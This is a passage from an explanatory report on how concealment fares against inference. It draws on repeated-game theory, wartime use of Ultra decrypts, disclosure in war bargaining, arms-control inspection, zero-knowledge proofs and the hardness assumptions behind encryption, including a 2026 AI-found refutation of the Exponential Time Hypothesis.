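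The total extra gain can therefore grow no faster than √*T*, so a hundred times as many rounds bring at most about ten times the gain. Sandomirskiy finds that in some games where ignoring the secret is worth exactly 0 at every belief, the total extra gain stays within a fixed limit no matter how many rounds are played.

One of his examples is a market in which an insider knows whether an asset is worth 0 or 1. In each round the insider and another trader name prices, and whoever names the higher price buys a unit from the other. If they can name any price, the insider's total profit over *T* rounds grows like √*T*, because the insider can change its price by a tiny amount and reveal very little. If prices have to be in whole cents, the insider must move by at least a cent to profit at all. This reveals the secret in a limited number of steps, and the total profit stays bounded.

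### What a smarter observer can change

In the three-column game, an observer that ignores the rows and always plays Right loses 2 a round, because the informed player can safely play Top in *a* and Bottom in *b*. An observer that knows the informed player's exact strategy and updates its beliefs correctly loses only 1. It already makes perfect use of the evidence, so greater intelligence can't reduce its loss any further.

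The observer doesn't even need a model of the informed player to do this. Renault describes a method, based on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell, in which the observer keeps two running averages, one of what it would have lost if the state were *a* and one for *b*. In the three-column game, it chooses columns to bring both averages down to 1 or less. This works against every strategy the informed player could use.

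Seeing more does help the observer. If the observer in the hiding game couldn't see the rows, the informed player could act on its secret in every round and earn 1/2 each time, twice what it earns when observed. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) covers observers who see only signals of what the other player did. The informed player can then safely use its secret in any way that leaves those signals unchanged.

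The three-column game also depends on the observer not seeing the payments. If it could see them, it would play Middle once. It would pay 0 in state *a* and 4 in state *b*, so one round would reveal the state, and the observer would pay nothing afterward. In this theory, then, concealment survives better reasoning by the observer but can fail when the observer gets a new source of evidence.

### Choosing what the other side learns

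Economists have applied the same geometry to cases where one side controls what the other learns. In Bayesian persuasion, a model Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, a sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule updates its belief and acts. Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2022) note in *Markovian Persuasion with Two States* that the field adapted its two main tools, the concave envelope and the requirement that the receiver's updated beliefs average out to its starting belief, from Aumann and Maschler.

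The bargaining example from the start of the report shows what a sender can gain. With 30% of A's strong, B made the low offer of 40 and fought every strong A. Now suppose that A commits beforehand to an inspection that passes every strong A and also passes three weak ones in seven. Out of 100 A's, 30 strong and 30 weak ones pass. B then thinks that an A that passed is 50% likely to be strong, which is just enough for an offer of 60. (Passing slightly fewer weak A's would break the tie.)

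Wars no longer occur, and A's average payoff rises from 46 to 52 while B's stays at 48. With a perfect detector, B received the whole gain from avoiding war instead. A therefore has good reason to accept scrutiny, as long as it is imperfect.

A must be able to commit to the inspection, since a weak A would want to rig it so that it always passes. The informed player in Aumann and Maschler's game doesn't need to commit, because a player in a zero-sum game loses nothing by announcing the best strategy.

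The receiver also has to know the rule. *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion* (Cheng, 2021) discusses a variant in which the rule is ambiguous and both sides judge their options by the worst case. The sender can then gain more than in ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

### How the Allies used decrypted messages

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a large share of Germany's enciphered radio traffic, much of it from the Enigma machine. The Allies called this intelligence Ultra. A message often lost its value within days, but the Allies needed to keep reading German traffic until the war ended. Each time they acted on a message, they risked losing that access, because the Germans could have become suspicious and made their ciphers more secure.

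Hinsley (1993), who had worked at Bletchley and became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, described the precautions in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. Before the Allies attacked a supply ship on its way to North Africa, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a report that the enemy would intercept. The enemy didn't know that commanders had deliberately put the aircraft or submarine where it would sight the ship.

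According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta. In fact it had 25 submarines and three aircraft. He gave these numbers in reply to a question after his talk, so they may be rough. An earlier lecture of the same name, Hinsley (1992), says that the attacks sank 45% of the cargo that sailed in October 1942.

A reconnaissance flight is good cover only if a side without decrypts might also have found the ship. Suppose ordinary patrols find a ship on one flight in five, while patrols guided by decrypts find one every time. An enemy who starts out 1% sure that Britain is reading its messages would be 56% sure after seeing three flights out of three succeed. Extra flights over empty sea would keep the enemy less suspicious, but they would use fuel and lose aircrew. The Axis presumably noticed mainly the flights that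 found ships, and a very large air force would explain those as well as decrypts would.

In the Atlantic, the British used decrypts to steer convoys around German submarines. Hinsley said in a 1992 lecture that this saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941. This use of decrypts was harder to disguise, because the Germans had more and more submarines at sea but saw fewer and fewer convoys. The British therefore spread a rumor that their radar could find a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. They told pilots to repeat the story if captured and questioned, and let German prisoners write home about it. When the Germans investigated, their cipher experts insisted that Enigma was safe, and the inquiry blamed radar.

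American commands had their own rules for using Ultra. A postwar report in the records of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes the work of some 28 officers who brought Ultra to army and air commanders in Europe. Their hardest task was to stop commanders from acting on it without a cover story. Commanders would have to answer for losing a battle, and they sometimes found the temptation almost too strong to resist.

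One morning a decrypt showed many German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The air command sent a pilot on a reconnaissance flight that included the area, and he reported the vehicles. Fighter-bombers then attacked and claimed more than 400 of them. In March 1945, a message revealed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer shells for Germany's western front. American bombers destroyed both within hours and hit at least two similar targets nearby as cover. The Americans accepted some waste to make their actions harder to interpret, as the informed player does by sometimes picking Bottom in state *a*.

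Other uses of Ultra left almost nothing for the enemy to see. The officers found it most valuable for judging which reports from prisoners, agents and photographs were right. Ultra also let the Allies check what the Germans believed. Two American army groups kept maps of where the Germans thought Allied forces were, and used them to plan deceptions. The informed player in the theory has to calculate what the observer believes, but the Allies could often read it in decrypted messages.

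The German inquiry shows that the theory can overestimate observers. Even a player who updates perfectly never comes to believe something it has assigned zero probability, and the German experts seem to have put the chance that Enigma was being read close to zero. Hinsley thought their confidence was nearly justified, since Bletchley needed machinery that nobody had imagined before. Ultra therefore lasted partly because of German misjudgment, as well as Allied cover, and an opponent better at modeling the Allies might have ended it sooner.

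### The Coventry legend

The best-known story about sacrificing lives to protect Ultra is false. On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers attacked Coventry and killed 507 civilians. According to the legend, Winston Churchill knew the target in advance and let the city burn to protect the secret. *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) is a rebuttal despite its title, and traces the story to books by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

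Churchill's official biographer, Gilbert (2008), checked the government files. On 12 November, decrypts showed that a big raid was coming but not where. Air Intelligence listed five possible targets, all in London, the Thames Valley or the coasts of Kent and Essex. A captured German pilot had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but analysts doubted him because newer information pointed to London. Churchill was leaving for the country on the 14th when he read the latest intelligence. He turned back because he expected an attack on the capital, and spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it.

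When German radio beams revealed that Coventry was the real target, the Air Ministry sent bombers against the airfields the raiders were expected to use, kept fighters over the city and called in fire engines from surrounding towns. A week earlier, Churchill had ordered stronger anti-aircraft defenses for Coventry. The records do show more ordinary costs. Commanders waited while a pilot confirmed what they already knew, and aircraft bombed targets chosen as cover.

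### Changing secrets, shared interests and secrets on both sides

If the secret can change, the informed player can no longer rely on a single revelation at the start. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, study a state that switches at random times. After each revelation, the observer's belief drifts back toward the long-run odds, so the informed player alternates between staying silent and revealing some information, and may never run out of private information to use.

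Enigma changed in this way too when German submarines began using a more complex version in February 1942, which Bletchley couldn't read until December. During those months, what the Germans had inferred from convoy movements in 1941 was a poor guide to whether the British could still read their messages.

Zero-sum play is also a strong assumption. Britain wanted the Soviet Union to benefit from Ultra but knew that Germany was reading some Soviet ciphers, so it sent Moscow summaries that it attributed to senior German officers leaking information through Switzerland. Sharing a secret can be risky even when two sides want the same outcome, because a third party may be listening.

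When both players have secrets, knowing the opponent's strategy can help, whereas the observer gained nothing from it when only one player had a secret. Renault gives an example, due to Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, of an endless game in which one player can guarantee itself at most −1/4 a round, while the other can hold it to no less than 0. Either player can therefore gain up to 1/4 a round by knowing the other's strategy and responding to it.

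## Would capable players reveal their strength if they could?

In the repeated games above, a player could give its secret away only through its actions, but sometimes a side can prove what it knows. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The garrison had already beaten off one attack, and its commander, John Wilder, did not believe the Confederates' claims about their numbers. He asked to see for himself. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) gives this and similar cases as evidence that soldiers have often found easy, convincing ways to reveal their strength.

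If proof is that easy, it is puzzling that secrets about strength ever cause wars. Economists have an argument that they shouldn't.

### Why silence gives a weak side away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published the argument in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call this process unraveling.

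Suppose A is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong, which gives it a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of winning a war against B. The prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. This time the two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally, so an A that proves its strength gets 40, 50 or 60. If A stays silent, B offers the average of these amounts across the types that B believes are staying silent.

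| Types that B believes are silent | B's offer to a silent A | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, middling and strong | 50 | Strong (gets 60) |
| Weak and middling | 45 | Middling (gets 50) |
| Weak only | 40 | Nobody |

The strong A discloses first. Staying silent would then make the middling A look weaker than it is, so it discloses too, and B can tell that any A still silent is weak. B learns A's strength without a detector, and there is no war.

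Small changes to the assumptions can stop this. If proof costs A 8, a strong A still pays for it, because the remaining 52 is more than it would get from silence or war. A middling A would be left with 42, so it can do better by staying silent alongside the weak and taking 45. (If B expects middling sides to pay for proof, silence brings only 40 and they do pay, so either outcome can last.)

B also has to know that A could have proved its strength. Suppose half the A's of each type have no means of proof. Weak A's that could disclose now stay silent, because B can't tell them from A's that have no proof, and B offers a silent A 47.5. A strong A without proof rejects that offer because it expects 50 from war.

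A must also gain something from B knowing its strength. In the first bargaining example, B made a single final offer, and a strong A got exactly what war would have given it. A strong A in that position has no reason to prove its strength if doing so leaves it even slightly worse off.

Milgrom's buyer can respond to what a seller reveals only by buying more or less of the product. A rival who learns about an army can prepare to fight it, so the army has stronger reasons to hide its strength than the seller has to hide its product's quality.

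### Choosing to be unreadable

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, begin with two states that have no secrets. Each decides how much to arm before they bargain. In a large class of models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war.

A one-sided version with the earlier numbers shows how this can happen. A wins a war with probability 0.5, or 0.7 if it has secretly armed at a cost of 5, and B makes one final offer. If B were sure that A had armed, it would offer 60, and A could have saved the 5 by not arming. If B were sure that A had not armed, it would offer 40, and A would do better to arm and fight. In equilibrium A therefore randomizes, arming half the time, and B offers 60 three times in four. War breaks out when B makes the low offer to an armed A, which happens one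 time in eight.

Lindsey notes that Meirowitz and Sartori's model becomes peaceful if states can reveal their arms perfectly. In the example, A would then arm every time and show it. The wars would stop, but A would spend twice as much on weapons, and the total waste would not change.

Other states hide an army they have already decided to use. In the autumn of 1950, China secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea to stop American-led United Nations forces from conquering it. Soldiers had to stand motionless whenever aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. The UN command, which had over 440,000 troops, thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops. It attacked on 24 November, and the Chinese defeated the offensive. A visible army might have deterred the advance, so why did China hide it?

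Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that a strong side wants its rival to respect its strength while they bargain but to underestimate it if they fight. In his model, a rival that rejects a demand can arm further before the war, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. The strong side therefore sometimes makes the modest demand a weak side would make, accepting less from a possible bargain for the chance to fight an unprepared enemy.

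The rival's suspicion limits how often this works. Suppose 60 of every 100 opponents are strong, and the rival arms if it thinks the chance that an opponent making a modest demand is strong is more than one in three. Then 20 of the strong opponents can hide among the 40 weak ones. If being caught unprepared becomes more dangerous, the rival will arm at a lower chance, say one in five, and only 10 can hide. So strong sides feign weakness less often when surprise does more damage.

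Scholars disagree about the Korean case. Some think China's warnings were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others think China was eager to fight. China also had a simpler reason for secrecy. As Slantchev mentions, American aircraft could have destroyed exposed troops before they reached the front.

According to Lindsey, free and credible proof would also remove the danger of war in Slantchev's model. In Lindsey's own model the danger remains, because the enemy can use what it learns to choose a better defense. Suppose A has a plan of attack that would succeed 80% of the time as a surprise and 60% of the time if B expected it. If A reveals the plan, the two sides settle and A gets 60. If A launches a surprise attack instead, it expects 80 − 10 = 70, so it prefers to fight.

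This resembles the American position before the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, and 3,000 to 5,000 from a sweep through the desert to the west. Iraq prepared for the direct assault. The Americans could easily have shown that the desert route was feasible, since most of their satellite navigation receivers were commercial models, but Iraq could then have moved its troops there.

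Weak sides can also gain from secrecy. In 1756, Britain greatly overestimated the danger of a French invasion across the English Channel and kept too many ships at home. This left it badly placed to defend France's intended target, the Mediterranean island of Minorca, which France seized. The usual models don't capture this effect, because in them overestimating a rival only makes a side more generous.

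### Capabilities that spoil when shown

Some military advantages depend on secrecy for much longer than a surprise attack does. A navy that can track a rival's missile submarines, for instance, may lose that ability once the rival learns of it. Green and Long call such assets clandestine capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019). A state has to reveal one to gain any political benefit from it, but doing so invites countermeasures. Green and Long argue that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the rival might fail to counter it.

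A state can also reveal part of the secret. Holmes (2020) suggests in *Article Review 145* that a navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain range while hiding the missile's technical details. He adds that total secrecy also has military drawbacks, because a crew that never practices with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Partial disclosure is harder when a rival insists on checking. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), argue that inspectors who look closely enough to catch cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. They call this the transparency–security tradeoff.

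In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected side keeps an arms control agreement only if inspectors are likely enough to catch it cheating. The inspecting side keeps the agreement only if it hasn't learned so much that attacking or building up its own arms looks better. Suppose inspectors must catch 70% of cheating to deter it, but inspections that catch more than 50% reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then no level of inspection works, although both sides would gain from an agreement. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some agreement would always be possible.

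Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. To verify the suspension, they needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security office that guarded him and had concealed the programs. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials, reasoning like Milgrom's buyer, took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. They were wrong, because Saddam also had his own safety as a reason to withhold information.

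Coe and Vaynman reject a common explanation of Saddam's behavior, that he wanted Iran to think he might have such weapons. They cite research that found no evidence for it and ample evidence against it.

Sometimes states avoid disclosure to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for limits on armies and air forces, partly because its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level." The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could easily count during construction.

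### What inspectable agents could do

AI agents might be able to share the facts a rival needs without revealing the facts it could exploit. Clifton describes how AGIs could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would then report only what the originals needed to reach a bargain.

AGIs could also reveal their strength conditionally. Suppose A can't prove its strength without exposing the design of a secret weapon. B could first bind itself not to use the design against A, and A could then reveal everything. They could settle the dispute by a lottery that gives A the same chance of winning as it would have had in a war.

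Clifton also gives reasons why AGIs might fight anyway. Building a more transparent successor could take time, and an agent that stopped to do it might fall dangerously behind. AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. Even once they can, they might find it hard to check that a rival had disclosed its real private information. And disclosure doesn't help if two agents have already committed to incompatible demands.

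The first two problems could disappear as the agents improve, but checking might remain difficult. A has to know that the program it inspects is the one B runs. Much of B's strength may also lie in factories and weapons, which A could not verify by inspecting a copy of B.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Cryptographers have a precise version of selective disclosure called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

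A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a color-blind observer. The prover wants to show that the balls differ without saying which is which. The observer holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. A prover who sees the colors can always tell whether the observer swapped them, while one who is bluffing has to guess and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The observer learns only that the balls differ, since they already knew the right answer each time.

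If secure encryption is possible, a prover can do the same for any statement that has a proof a computer can check quickly. A government could publish an encrypted list of its missiles in a form it can't later alter, and prove that the list contains at least 500 without revealing where any of them are. But the proof is only about the list, so a government that had made up all 500 entries could give the same proof.

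Connecting the list to real missiles requires a measurement. Coe and Vaynman describe a simple method used under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. A sensor at a missile plant showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test for nuclear warheads. The inspected country secretly preloads detectors with counts chosen so that, after neutrons have passed through a genuine warhead, all the detectors show the same total. Inspectors learn nothing about the design from this uniform result, but a fake would produce a pattern. The country prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the warhead under test and which on a reference warhead, so the country can't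 prepare a set to match a fake.

The inspectors still need a reference warhead that they know is genuine, and both sides have to trust the equipment. The test also doesn't cover warheads that the country hasn't presented. It could help a state prove that it has a weapon, but it couldn't have helped Iraq prove that it had none.

### When exposure prompts an attack

Proof of strength can prevent a war if the strength already exists. If the strength is still growing, proof of it may instead provoke a war, because the rival may decide to attack while it can.

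Suppose the prize now yields 100 a year for ten years. A war costs each side 100 and gives the winner the yield from all the remaining years. A would win half the time today but 80% of the time next year, when it finishes a secret weapon. B makes the offers, as before.

If B knows nothing about the weapon, it offers A 400 over the ten years, which is what A expects from war, and there is peace for now. If B discovers the program, it compares waiting with attacking today, which is worth 500 − 100 = 400 to B. If it waits, B can get at most the whole 100 this year. After that, A will demand at least 720 − 100 = 620 of the remaining 900, which leaves B with at most 280. Waiting is therefore worth at most 380 to B, so it attacks, which is the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

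If B found out only after A had finished the weapon, B would not attack, because it would expect to lose. If A had known from the beginning that B would see the program, A would not have started it, because the resulting war would bring A no more than the 400 it already had. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about military investments in general. When rivals can see the decision to arm, the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid shifts in power, and peace prevails.

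When a state can hide that decision, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Rivals who expect this may attack without conclusive evidence, so hiding a program does not reliably protect a state either. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq largely to end weapons programs that Iraq had suspended years earlier.

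## Does more computing power help the code breaker or the code maker?

Zero-knowledge proofs work only if the other side can't break the encryption behind them. Encryption is an unusually clear contest between concealment and modeling, because mathematicians can count the steps each side must take.

A cipher uses a key, a secret string of bits (zeros and ones), to turn a message into ciphertext. Everyone can know how the cipher works as long as the key stays secret. An attacker with no better method can try every possible key, which is called brute force.

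### Why faster computers favor the code maker

A key of *k* bits has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to search, and ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024. If attackers' computers become a thousand times faster, users can restore their old safety margin by adding ten bits.

Code makers can use longer keys with very little extra computation. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the main cipher in use today, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Moving from the shortest key to the longest adds about 40% to the user's computation and multiplies the attacker's search by 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

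DES, the standard that AES replaced, had keys of only 56 bits. Smart and Thomé (2021), in *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes*, describe a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built in 1998 for $200,000. It could find a DES key in 22 hours. Renting enough cloud computers to do the same cost an estimated $14,700 in 2012 and $4,500 in 2018. Adding two bits to the key would have more than offset that fall in price. AES-128 keys are 72 bits longer than DES keys, and the estimated cost of finding one in 2018 was about $10<sup>25</sup>, or roughly a hundred billion years of world economic output.

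When code makers and code breakers both get faster computers, the breakers fall further behind. An early example is Ralph Merkle's 1978 method for letting two strangers agree on a key while others listen. One stranger sends a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a different key and label. The other picks a puzzle at random, solves it and announces the label. Each has then done about a million steps, but an eavesdropper must solve half the puzzles on average, which takes 500 billion. If everyone's computers become a thousand times faster, the strangers can use a billion puzzles of a billion steps each. The eavesdropper's task then takes a thousand times as long, even on the faster computer.

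Merkle wanted a still larger gap between the code maker's work and the code breaker's. *Is there a public-key algorithm whose best-known attack is exponential-time?* (Schoen, 2024) quotes his prediction that an exponential method would almost surely replace traditional techniques.

RSA, which also dates from 1978, comes closer to this. The user multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, *N*. Anyone can encrypt a message with *N*, but decrypting it requires a secret that the user calculates from the primes. Anyone who can factor *N* can calculate the secret too. The time this takes with the best published method for ordinary computers grows roughly like

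*e*<sup>1.923 (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup></sup>.

This is slower than exponential growth in the length of *N*, so RSA needs much longer keys than AES. By this formula, a user with a 2,048-bit key must add about 440 bits to offset a thousandfold gain in computing. The longer key less than doubles the user's own work.

### The cipher that no inference can break

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher called the one-time pad is safe even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Its key is a string of random letters as long as the message. Each key letter shifts the matching message letter by its position in the alphabet, with A shifting by 0 and B by 1.

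Suppose an observer intercepts the ciphertext QKVDNP. The message is ATTACK if the key was QRCDLF, and RETIRE if the key was ZGCVWL. Every other six-letter message also has its own key, and all keys are equally likely. The observer should therefore give an attack the same odds after seeing the ciphertext as before.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy always requires a key at least as long as the message. If there were fewer keys than possible messages, an observer could try every key on the ciphertext and rule out any message that no key produces. To send a gigabyte in perfect secrecy, two parties must first share a gigabyte of random key by some safe route, and they can use it only once. If they use it for two messages, an analyst can subtract one ciphertext from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the messages, which is often enough to reconstruct both.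 The one-time pad also doesn't hide who sent a message, when they sent it, or how long it was.

Practical ciphers use a short key for a lot of text. After a few dozen letters of English, usually only one 128-bit key turns the ciphertext into something readable, so the observer has enough evidence to identify the message but no feasible way to find the key. Practical encryption depends entirely on limits to what the observer can compute, so it would not survive perfect reasoning by the observer, as concealment did in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games.

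### What practical encryption assumes

Nobody has proved that those limits exist. Cryptographers need a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient method that is given the output for a randomly chosen input must have only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Cryptographers have proved that secure encryption with short shared keys is possible if and only if one-way functions exist.

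Proving that they exist would also settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with William Gasarch. Checking whether 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every group of 300.

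Finding a key is a problem of the same kind, since an attacker who has one message and its ciphertext can quickly check any proposed key. If P = NP, and the algorithm for solving such problems is fast enough to use, every cipher with a short key can be broken. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

Even if P ≠ NP, secure encryption might not be possible. P ≠ NP means only that some cases of certain problems are hard to solve, whereas a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what mathematicians had proved, and mathematicians still don't know which one we live in.

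| World | What is true there | What encryption can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as good | Only what one-time pads cover |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist but almost never come up | Only what one-time pads cover |
| Pessiland | Hard cases come up often, but there are no one-way functions | Only what one-time pads cover |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Messages between parties who already share a short key |
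| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption, such as RSA, is possible | Messages between strangers as well |

Internet security assumes Cryptomania, and the evidence for that assumption is mostly that attacks have failed. According to *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2012), researchers typically conjecture that a well-studied cipher is exactly as strong as the best known attack suggests.

Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), points out that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. Smart and Thomé give less weight to long records of failure like this one, because the first important improvements on naive methods came only in the early 1970s. The 1978 paper that introduced RSA estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century of computing. Numbers of that size were factored only about a decade later, partly because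 mathematicians had found better methods.

### When a new method removes the gap

In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer, a machine that computes with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. His method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one tries another.)

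For a 600-digit number, the pattern is normally far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold a huge number of powers in one combined state and make them interfere, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the pattern's length.

The effect on key length is drastic. The following figures are approximate.

| Attack | Change the user makes | User's work | Attacker's work |
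|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force on AES | 128-bit key to 256-bit key | × 1.4 | × 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Ordinary factoring of RSA | 2,048-bit key to 4,096-bit key | × 8 | × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Shor's algorithm on RSA | 2,048-bit key to 4,096-bit key | × 8 | × 8 |

Lengthening an RSA key adds as much work for the user as for an attacker running Shor's algorithm. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other widely used public-key system, also fails against the algorithm because it too contains a repeating pattern. AES has no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack on it, which Lov Grover published in 1996, only halves the key's effective length, so doubling the key length restores the original level of security.

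Bellovin notes that predictions vary widely on when, or whether, anyone will build a large enough quantum computer. But an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them decades later, and the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. To protect a message for that long, a cipher has to withstand methods that nobody has discovered yet.

In *What AI Cannot Solve*, Zhang (2026) argues that AI threatens encryption mainly by finding new methods of attack rather than by adding computing power. Users can calculate how many extra key bits will offset faster computers, but they can't do that for an unknown method, and against some methods no number of bits would be enough. Zhang suggests looking for ciphers based on problems that no algorithm can solve in general, such as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Zhang acknowledges that the particular cases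 a cipher uses may still be easy to solve.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models overturned a well-known assumption about how hard a problem called 3-SAT is. The problem involves *n* on/off switches and a list of rules that each mention at most three of them. For example, a rule might require switch 5 to be on unless switch 8 is on or switch 9 is off. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

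The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case. A clever method could lower *c*, but not past a fixed limit. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the new running time, leaving aside smaller factors, as

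2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>,

where the *O* stands for an unspecified constant multiplier. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so for large enough *n* it falls below *cn* no matter how small *c* is.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with an example that has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3." Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, a computer can't split the problem into parts and solve each separately. The method adds a parameter, *T*, that gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3. A formula that counts good settings then gives 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1, the problem splits into two easy parts with 3 and 1 good settings, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to *T*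 = 0 gives the true count of 5.

The savings are so small because large problems need several positions of the dial and a lot of extra work at each one. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant were 3, the general bound would beat trying every setting only for problems with more than about 10<sup>126</sup> switches, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own parameters to work out that its best algorithm tries every setting unless the switches and rules number at least 2<sup>131071</sup>.

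A cipher is also protected because translating it into 3-SAT makes the search much larger. An AES key has 128 bits, but a 3-SAT version of the key search would need thousands of switches to represent the cipher's intermediate steps. With 10,000 switches and a hidden constant of 1, even the slightly better bound that OpenAI proved for problems with few rules per switch comes to about 2<sup>3300</sup> steps, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for brute force.

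The refutation still matters for cryptography, because the case for the hypothesis resembled the case for many ciphers. Experts had searched for a better method for decades without finding one, and they trusted the hypothesis enough to build on it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of other results depended on it. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI posted its own paper the next day. If two companies can independently find the same thing almost simultaneously, a third party could presumably find an attack on a cipher and keep it secret.

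But the hypothesis was also unusually easy to refute, since even a tiny saving was enough. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, which allows small savings but rules out any algorithm that takes 2<sup>*n*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps or fewer, or the same with any other fixed power below 1. Most of the old results still hold under it, with slightly weaker bounds. Fortnow adds that the new algorithm does not speed up other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. And RSA's security never depended on factoring being exponentially hard, because known factoring methods already took less than exponential time. The refutation is therefore a reason to put less trust in experts' failed searches for faster algorithms, but it is not evidence against any particular cipher.

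### Optiland

If P = NP with a practical algorithm, computers could find proofs, designs and schedules as easily as they check them, but encryption with short keys would be impossible. Fortnow thinks AI is bringing the benefits without that loss, creating a world he calls Optiland. When he argued this in 2022, he conceded that machine learning still failed at simple arithmetic and was a long way from checking the proofs in his papers. By 2026, when Computational Complexity published *Another Step Towards Optiland*, AI models were finding such proofs themselves. He asks what P = NP would let people do, besides break codes, that they can't already do by other means.

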